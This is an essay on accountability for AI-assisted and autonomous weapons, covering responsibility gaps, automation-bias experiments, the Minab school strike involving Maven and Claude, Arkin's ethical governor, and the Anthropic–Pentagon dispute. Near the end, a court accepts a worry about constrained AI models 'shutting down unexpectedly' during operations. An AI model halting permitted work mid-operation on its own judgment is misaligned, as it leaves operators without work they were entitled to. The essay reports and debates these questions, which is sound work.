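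His argument is weakest on the commander. The aircraft in his example forms its own reasons, whereas today's autonomous weapons attack whatever matches a category. A commander who sends one along a road cannot know which truck it will hit. But she can find out how often it mistakes a bus for a truck and whether buses use the road, so she controls the risk, though not the particular death.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, Filler argues that commanders are not permitted to use a system in a given place if they cannot reliably understand how it will behave there, and that those who authorise it anyway are to blame. Filler attributes any gap in responsibility to an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, not to the technology.

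In the remaining case, the army has tested the weapon honestly and the commander has picked an empty road, but the drone can still kill a family through an error nobody had seen before. Nobody was reckless, so nobody deserves punishment, just as when a well-made shell has a faulty fuse. Such deaths are accidents, and a few of them would not make a weapon uniquely wrong to use. But Sparrow's argument becomes much stronger if armies come to rely on systems whose errors nobody can estimate.

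### What the law can reach

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which a drone cannot do. Lawyers could extend it by treating the machine as a subordinate, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm defends a similar view of moral responsibility. A prosecutor would still need evidence that the commander had some warning, such as poor test results or earlier mistakes.

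A charge of reckless deployment would not require a guilty subordinate, because it concerns the commander's own conduct. The prosecutor would have to show that she knew of a serious risk to civilians and accepted it without justification. International courts have not agreed whether this is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

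States are also responsible for violations by their armed forces and owe compensation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. By then the Navy had decorated the ship's captain for his time in command. The families received some compensation, but a captain in a similar position would not have learned from this case to expect personal consequences for a mistake.

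The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants to build on state responsibility. In *War Torts* (2016), she points out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation rather than punishment, and modern tort law developed largely in response to industrial accidents. Crootof proposes that states should likewise have to pay for "war torts", meaning serious violations of international humanitarian law, even if no one is convicted of a crime.

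Under a system of war torts, victims could claim compensation from a state without proving what an officer was thinking, and a defence ministry would have a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes. But the officer at the screen would not pay anything, and a rich state could treat compensation as a running cost. Few states at war would let an international court decide what they owe. War torts would probably do more to help bereaved families and influence weapons purchases than to encourage restraint at the moment of attack.

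### Proving what someone meant to do

Filler replies to the worry that machines lack intent by pointing out that weapons have never had any. The intent has always belonged to the person who authorises their use. This is right, but it doesn't help a prosecutor much, because the person who authorised the strike usually intended something lawful.

An officer might approve a strike on a truck beside a farmhouse because her screen shows "military truck". If the truck is really a family's removal van, she has killed civilians while intending to destroy a military vehicle. To convict her of deliberately attacking civilians, a prosecutor has to show that she didn't believe the screen. Her best defence is that the army had approved the software and told her to use it.

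Other people may have known more, but each knew only a part. An engineer may have known that the recognition network confuses some vehicles, an analyst that the images were old, and a more senior officer that the staff had little time for checks. None of them meant to kill a family, so investigators looking for recklessness need to find a warning that a particular person saw and dismissed. Without a record of such warnings, they will find it very hard to tell an honest mistake from one that somebody was willing to risk.

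### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, warns that blame may soon fall on operators of automated systems who had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares these operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, they protect the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely done. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and gave too little attention to a design that left pilots out of practice and then required them to take over in an emergency.

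An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, while the people who set the pace and bought the software are harder to identify. Filler describes blame shifting in the same way, with leaders pleading that they lacked knowledge or control and responsibility falling on people below them. An officer who expects to be blamed whatever she does has little reason to be careful and good reason to leave the job.

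Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an online survey in three countries to find out whom the public would blame. They recruited 398 people, of whom 307 passed their checks. Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, and whose pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Depending on the version, the pilot was either an experienced man called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were from 1 to 7.

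The table gives the differences between the two versions in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot by | General more responsible when he sent the AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
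| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, and they assigned about the same average responsibility to the general and the pilot together. When the pilot was an AI, they shifted some of its share to the general. The general still got less than a human pilot would have, and the AI's rating was above the middle of the scale overall. Many participants were willing to hold the AI morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at doing so with a robot.

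Part of the blame therefore went to something that nobody can punish or shame. An army that wants to protect its officers could exploit this by talking about the AI's mistakes. Kneer and Christen consider such deliberate misdirection a serious threat, and they cite experiments by Feier and colleagues in which superiors were punished less after delegating a task to a machine than after delegating it to a person. The survey does not test Elish's warning, because its story has no junior operator between the general and the machine.

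### Does expecting to answer make people more careful?

The best evidence comes from experiments on automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit and found that those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had to answer for either their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer automation errors.

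Professional airline pilots responded differently in another experiment, in which they flew simulated flights and the automation sometimes gave wrong information or missed a problem. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

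The pilots' result may mean that imposed accountability works only if people come to feel it. Or conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, with neither causing the other. The researchers noticed the association only when they went back through their data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Airline pilots already answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

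*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes the experiment closest to targeting. Fifty-two students searched images in a simulated combat identification task, helped by an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. This is encouraging, because an army would want its officers to think for themselves when their aid is unreliable. But the experiment had four conditions, so if the groups were equal, each had only 13 students.

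Overall, accountability seems to make people check more, at least when they are not already used to answering for their work. All these studies measured mistakes. A more careful officer will spare some civilians the software wrongly marked as fighters, but she may still feel no reluctance about a strike that the rules allow.

The effect also depends on who asks the questions. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to provide it. The Israeli officers who used Lavender were accountable to superiors who shouted at them for more targets. Answering only to those superiors would make an officer less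 restrained.

### Answering for the process or the result

An army can judge an officer by whom her strikes killed or by how she decided on them. Families and newspapers understandably care about the dead. But judging the result has a serious weakness as a way to make officers careful, because the result depends heavily on luck.

Suppose a careful officer and a careless one each approve 20 strikes, and the chance of killing civilians by mistake in each strike is 1 per cent for the careful officer and 5 per cent for the careless one. The chance that the careful officer makes at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The chance that the careless officer makes none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An army that judged only by results would punish nearly one in five careful officers and clear more than a third of careless ones.

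Information about results is also slow to arrive and one-sided. Her superiors learn at once if a fighter got away because she hesitated, but they may never learn who died under a collapsed house. Fear of a bad result may even make her more likely to follow the machine's recommendation, because "the system advised it" is easier to defend than a hunch that went wrong.

If she answers for the process, she knows in advance what she has to do. She must have recent images, find out who uses the building, ask about anything that doesn't fit, and be able to explain her conclusion. A reviewer can check this for any strike, including the many that went well. She may learn just to tick boxes, but reviewers can reduce that risk by picking strikes at random and questioning her about the evidence, instead of only checking that the form is complete.

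The experiments on automation bias leave the matter unsettled, because holding people accountable for accuracy and performance helped, and both are closer to results than to process. But experimenters know the right answer and can give everyone equally fair cases, while armies rarely know the right answer or can ensure that cases are equally fair.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. When bombs began to fall on Tehran, the teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father took his 10-year-old son home and heard the explosions ten minutes later. He had offered a lift to two small relatives, who said their own father was coming.

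Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger, 26 worked at the school and five were parents. Other counts differ slightly. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had long been a school, and many signs of this were visible from outside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

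The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, says an American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years late.

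Cohen reported in July, in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders also had a more general warning. Databases carried notices that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

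### What Maven and Claude did

The American military used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, throughout the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

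Its part in this strike is less clear. Albergotti (2026) blames people in the earliest detailed account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades, since the military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets. Software that compared old and new images, or a simple internet search, might have prevented the attack. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison in the last day or two before the strike, when reviewers would have rechecked the targets.

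A later account puts more of the blame on the software. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review as describing a series of preventable failures. One was relying too much on Palantir's AI, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Another was cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

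Both accounts can be true. People put the wrong entry on the list and failed to remove it, and software may then have carried the error through planning so quickly that few of them looked at it again. Officers may also have assumed that a system combining so many sources had already caught such an obvious error. That last point is a guess that only the full findings could confirm.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that the head of Palantir's British business has said militaries decide how to use AI in targeting. That fairly describes who gives the orders, but it is a weaker defence if the product made people more likely to trust old data, for example by not showing how old an image was. Nobody outside the investigation can check whether the product did this.

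Maven at the time reportedly included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. If he did not know, the company could not have corrected any mistake Claude might have made.

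People made every decision that the reports on Minab mention, and no machine chose the school on its own, so Sparrow's responsibility gap does not describe the case well. A prosecutor would have trouble because so many people each made a small contribution while believing that the building was a naval facility. The warnings about old intelligence are the best evidence of recklessness so far, because they suggest that particular commanders knew of a risk and accepted it for the sake of speed.

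### Nine months without a report

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours, according to Torpey. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, which was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

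A general from outside US Central Command, which runs the war, led the investigation. Members of Congress said he submitted a first version of the report in April, but it went to Central Command, which kept it. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. An American official replied that the report needed more work because the failures went back years.

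The third stage of the damage assessment, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries it out after a notable strike. A year earlier, the agency had found that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had done less damage than President Donald Trump claimed. The finding angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources thought leaders did not want a repeat. The official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage.

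*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress in July. Trump said around the same time that he had not read the report and did not think the US was responsible. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

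The Pentagon has acted faster before. In August 2021 an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul. Within a month the department had explained what happened and accepted responsibility, though it announced that December that it would punish nobody. The families in Minab have had no explanation, and nobody has been blamed. An officer approving strikes today could reasonably conclude from Minab that nobody will question her in public for a long time.

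### A record of each decision

A decision log is a record that software or staff make while a strike is being planned. To help with accountability, it needs to include the evidence the approver saw, the age of that evidence, the software's recommendation, any warnings, and the time she took to decide. If she overrode a warning, it should also include her reason in her own words.

Filler distinguishes tracing a decision from holding someone accountable for it. A log can show how a decision came about, but a person still has to read it and make someone answer for the decision. Filler also thinks AI can improve on older methods, because software can record which options people rejected, while the reasoning of tired officers has always been hard to reconstruct. The experiment with airline pilots supports this. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" seeing signals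 that had never appeared, and an honest officer could make the same mistake about a truck.

In the Minab case, a good log would show who saw the warnings about old intelligence, who decided to go ahead, and whether anyone objected. It could also protect junior staff from becoming Elish's crumple zone, by showing that they had twenty seconds to decide or that a commander had already dismissed the warning. Commanders may not want such logs for the same reason, so someone outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

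A log may still do little to change how officers act before a killing. They will take more care over the log if they know that reviewers regularly read a random sample, and much less if reviewers open it only after a disaster.

### Investigators whom the command does not control

The Minab investigation was independent in that its leader came from outside Central Command, but the command received the report and decided who could read it. An independent investigator also needs power over publication. Congress could require that lawmakers receive the report on the same day as the command, and that the Pentagon publish an unclassified version by a fixed date. A determined government could still withhold the report, but it would find a missed deadline harder to explain than a review with no end date.

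Investigators also have to choose between learning what went wrong and punishing those responsible, because people who fear prosecution say less. Civil aviation separates the two. Accident investigators in the United States look for causes, and litigants cannot use their conclusions as evidence in a damages suit. An army could likewise send what it learns about old images and unconnected databases to every targeting team within days, while a separate inquiry considers whether anyone committed a crime. In Minab, holding back the interviews protected the inquiry but may have left other people at risk of another mistaken strike.

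Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster. An army can only find out whether its software is making things better or worse by checking afterwards.

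### Offices that look out for civilians

In late 2022 the Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence at the direction of Congress. Its work included updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Hegseth cut the office sharply, and the updates stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. Another former official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

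Both men were on the side that lost the argument inside the Pentagon, and nobody can be sure that a full-sized office would have found the school. Bryant says it was well known during his time there that the list was out of date. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system for more than three years when the office opened. But someone assigned to update the list would have had some chance of finding the school, which had a website, and the cuts removed most of that chance.

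Such an office can influence decisions without changing how anyone feels. If the list marks a building as a school, most officers will not strike it, and the few who want to will have to explain why. Software could help by comparing every proposed target with public maps, a check that targeting experts quoted by The Decoder recommend. Lewis says militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and lacks only institutional commitment.

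A defence secretary can shrink the office at will. Congress could protect its budget and minimum staff by law, and give it the right to hold up a planned strike until someone has checked the site. Commanders would resent the office for the delays, but a strike on a building that has stood for decades can usually wait a day.

### A name on each strike

The last measure is to name one person who approves each strike and answers for it, because when twelve people contribute to a decision, each can assume that somebody else checked the images.

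Naming an approver does little if she has no real choice, because the army has then only decided in advance whom to blame. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, but they did not hold the software's developer any more responsible. To have a real choice, the approver needs time, access to the evidence and the right to refuse.

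The navy offers a model for holding superiors responsible. Filler describes a captain who loses her command after her ship causes a negligent collision while she is asleep, because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. Removing her does not require proof of intent. Removal from command is a milder penalty than prison, so an army can fairly impose it on weaker evidence, and ambitious officers still fear it. The captain of the Vincennes was decorated, however, which shows that navies do not always apply this standard when the dead are foreign civilians.

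At least two named people should therefore answer for each strike in a fast campaign: the officer who approved the target, and the commander who set the pace and decided which checks to skip. The officer would answer for whether she looked at the evidence she had, and the commander would have to explain why that evidence was seven years old.

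## Refusal, and whether machines could show restraint instead

An officer who has to answer for a strike must be free to reject it. The law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, but also to refuse clearly criminal ones. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier cannot use a superior's order as a defense if the order was "manifestly unlawful", and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always qualify. American military courts ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful.

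The threshold is high because an army cannot function if soldiers obey only the orders they find convincing. The duty to refuse clearly covers an order to shoot prisoners, but it gives little help to an officer who only suspects that the truck beside the farmhouse is a removal van when her superiors have told her it carries shells.

### One order in several villages

The best-known wording of this test comes from an Israeli trial. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, a border police commander ordered his officers to shoot any Arab villager in their area who was outside after a new five o'clock curfew. Many were at work and had not heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon stopped people on their way home from the fields and killed nearly fifty of them, including women and children.

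Officers at other villages had received the same order, and several let latecomers go home. The court later wrote that a warning should fly over such an order "like a black flag". It convicted eight men, but all were free within a few years.

The same order rarely reaches several units on the same evening. Much of the difference between the villages came from who was in charge. The order had to pass through several people, and some were unwilling to carry it out.

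### When force takes fewer people

Suppose each person asked to take part in an unlawful attack has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the attack needs 50 people, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If it needs two, the chance is about 10 per cent.

One refusal may not stop an attack, since a commander can give the job to someone else. But real refusals are not independent, because each one affects the people who see it. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers then continued to 450 volts. A lone operator has no colleague whose refusal could encourage her own, and there are fewer people who might delay, ask for the order in writing or tell a journalist.

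The number of people needed to use force matters most when a government turns it on its own citizens. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed. With enough autonomous weapons, the coup leaders would not have needed Alpha's consent.

Automation also makes behaviour more uniform. If every drone in a fleet runs the same software, the same rules apply in every village, whether or not they protect people.

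States may also go to war more readily when fewer of their soldiers will die. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he defends them. He thinks critics understate it, because weapons that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason to hesitate. He answers that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern war.

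### The soldiers that armies actually have

Human restraint is worth preserving only if soldiers have enough of it, and an Australian inquiry gives reason to doubt that they do. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, spent four years investigating the conduct of Australian special forces in Afghanistan. In findings published in November 2020, he reported credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. The inquiry implicated 25 current or former members of the armed forces, some as accessories.

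Brereton wrote that none of these killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. He found credible information that patrol commanders had told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice called "blooding". Soldiers then put weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. These men belonged to a professional army with lawyers and clear rules, and they had a duty to refuse such orders. The juniors who shot prisoners obeyed anyway, and a code of silence kept the killings hidden for years.

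Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall short in all these respects, especially when they are in danger and unsure what is happening. Soldiers harm civilians through honest mistakes as well as crimes. Renic and Schwarz cite a study by Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm, that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification.

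Many critics also object that a machine cannot feel compassion. Heller replies that the law of war does not require compassion, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion can have bad results, as when grief for a dead comrade turns a patrol against a village. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people vouch for the weapon beforehand instead of supervising it.

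His demand for realism should apply to machines too. Soldiers are worse than critics imagine, but defence ministries supply weapons in a hurry, and those weapons use old data and run on settings chosen by commanders who want more targets. Lavender is a better guide to how armies use such software than a perfectly tested robot would be.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist at Georgia Tech, has done much of the work on how a machine might hold fire. He argues that engineers can build robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". A robot does not panic or want revenge. It also has no life to protect, so an army could send it toward a suspicious person and have it shoot only after that person has fired, while a soldier who waited that long might die.

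In work that he began publishing in 2007, Arkin designed what he called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. For the truck beside the farmhouse, it would work like this:

1. **Proposal:** The robot's control software proposes firing at the truck. Any proposal to use lethal force has to go through the governor.
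2. **Evidence:** The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements that its rules can use, such as "military truck" or "house within 40 metres".
3. **Prohibitions:** It checks the proposal against rules taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, for example because the truck is in a hospital's grounds, the governor blocks it.
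4. **Obligations:** It looks for an order that positively requires an attack on this target. If there is none, it blocks the attack, so the robot holds fire by default.
5. **Proportionality:** It compares the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions, looking for a combination that would destroy the truck with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's military importance allows, it blocks the attack.
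6. **Permission:** Only then can the weapon fire. A human can overrule the governor in either direction, but has to accept responsibility explicitly, and the system records this.

Arkin and his colleagues later added a running score that they called guilt. If an attack harms civilians more than the software had estimated, the score rises, and each time it passes a set limit the robot loses the use of another class of weapons. The score cannot fall during a mission. Although it involves no feeling, it makes further killing harder after a mistake, as one would want guilt to do.

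The researchers tested the governor in simulations. One was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulated aircraft also held fire.

The test showed that the rules worked when the evidence was correct. Obtaining that evidence is the hard part, because if the camera mistakes a removal van for a military truck in the second step, every later step relies on the mistake. The fifth step also needs somebody to decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for each target. If the Israeli army had entered its reported allowance of 15 civilians for a junior militant, the governor would have approved a strike expected to kill 14.

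Even so, the governor would keep to a limit better than a tired or vengeful person. If the allowance had been five, pressure from shouting superiors would not have made it miscount. It also would not have shot a prisoner to initiate a recruit. Arkin adds that robots working alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes. In Afghanistan, such a record might have exposed the killings years earlier if it had reached someone outside the patrol.

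### Killing without anger

Renic and Schwarz object that defenders of autonomous weapons consider only the atrocities soldiers commit in rage or fear. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and organised, and they quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover's view that "cold violence" should disturb us more than rage.

Their examples also come from outside the Nazi camps. In the Boer War, British columns swept the countryside in drives organised like a shooting party, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded or captured. In Vietnam, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, managed the war using statistics, the most important of which was the body count. Soldiers came to treat almost anyone in loose dark clothing as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death". The American drone programme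 began with a promise to strike only confirmed, highest-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had started "becoming too easy".

Renic and Schwarz use a 1973 article by the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. Kelman thought hatred of the victims mattered less than three conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. The authority that approves the violence often defers to someone higher. Routine gives people fewer occasions to decide and directs their attention to the details of the task instead of its meaning. Kelman thought dehumanisation also damages the killers, who stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

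Renic and Schwarz find all three conditions in autonomous weapons. Operators and commanders rarely understand how the software reaches its result, so they defer to it as they would to a superior. Programmers, commanders and operators divide the work of an attack, each doing a small technical task. The target becomes a set of measurements that either fits a category or does not. Renic and Schwarz don't equate this with genocide, and they grant that people constantly fail to show restraint. They worry that a machine cannot even recognise a reason to relent. They point to John Emery's idea of "meaningful inefficiencies", slow steps that give people time to think about what they are doing.

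The historical examples are weaker evidence about machines than Renic and Schwarz suggest, because people did all of that killing and devised the body count themselves. Automation could remove anyone who might have balked, and how much that matters depends on how often people do balk.

Brereton's findings support part of each argument. As Heller would expect, they show that good training and clear law do not make soldiers reliable. But blooding was a cold practice that soldiers could have carried out without fear or anger. A patrol commander authorised it, the planted weapons made it routine, and those involved gave no weight to the prisoners' lives. A machine's lack of emotion would therefore not have been its main advantage. It would have done better only if its rules forbade killing prisoners and no patrol commander could change them.

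### What evidence would decide between them

Arkin and Heller predict that machines will make fewer wrongful attacks than people under the same rules. An army could test this by showing human crews and autonomous systems the same recorded scenes, including wounded fighters, people trying to surrender and civilians carrying objects that look like weapons. Outsiders should choose the scenes, and the crews should include tired people who have just been under fire. If the machines did better, the army would still need to compare deaths in similar real missions, with independent investigators counting the civilians among the dead.

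Renic and Schwarz, by contrast, predict that armies will attack more people and loosen their standards once killing becomes easier. Testing this requires records of how many attacks an army made, whom it counted as a target and how many civilian deaths it allowed, both before and after it adopted a weapon.

A weapon could kill fewer civilians per attack and still kill more in total. Suppose soldiers kill 10 civilians in 100 attacks, while a machine would kill only 5. If the army then uses the machine for 400 attacks because they have become easier to carry out, it kills 20 civilians.

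Researchers would also need to know how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders. They could include such an order in exercises without warning and record who objects. If almost nobody did, automation would remove little restraint, and the better remedy might be to replace soldiers for some tasks. If one officer in five objected, automation would remove a valuable restraint. Campo heard from 22 drone crew members who said they had delayed or refused a strike, which suggests that refusal is not negligible when people have time and a clear view. However, they were acting on doubts about a target, not defying a criminal order.

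For now, Arkin's side is most convincing about easily recognised targets that usually have no civilians nearby, such as missiles or tanks in open country. Where software picks individuals out of a population, the evidence from Lavender favours Renic and Schwarz, because officers said commanders lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets. But that system had people in the loop, so the evidence doesn't prove that the same people would have shown more restraint than an autonomous weapon.

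### A supplier that refused

Software companies now do work that armies once did themselves, so their employees and managers can refuse too. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Palantir's version of Maven later helped choose targets in Iran.

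The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was far more serious. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had access to special versions, called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

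In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. His objection is more like an engineer's refusal to certify a bridge than a soldier's refusal of a criminal order, because the Pentagon was asking only for uses it considered lawful. The objection could disappear once the models improve.

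Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, none of whom would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

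On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal designation followed in early March. The war on Iran began the day after the deadline, and Claude was reportedly still in use as part of Maven.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation, along with the wider bans. She ruled that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about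 "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

The company therefore remains excluded from Pentagon contracts under one law. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its request that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

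It is hard to find an attack that Anthropic's limits prevented. They were only written terms, and Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. They also did not cover decision support, so Claude could help staff sort through possible targets in Iran without breaching either restriction, as long as people made the decisions.

### The terms other laboratories accepted

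In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

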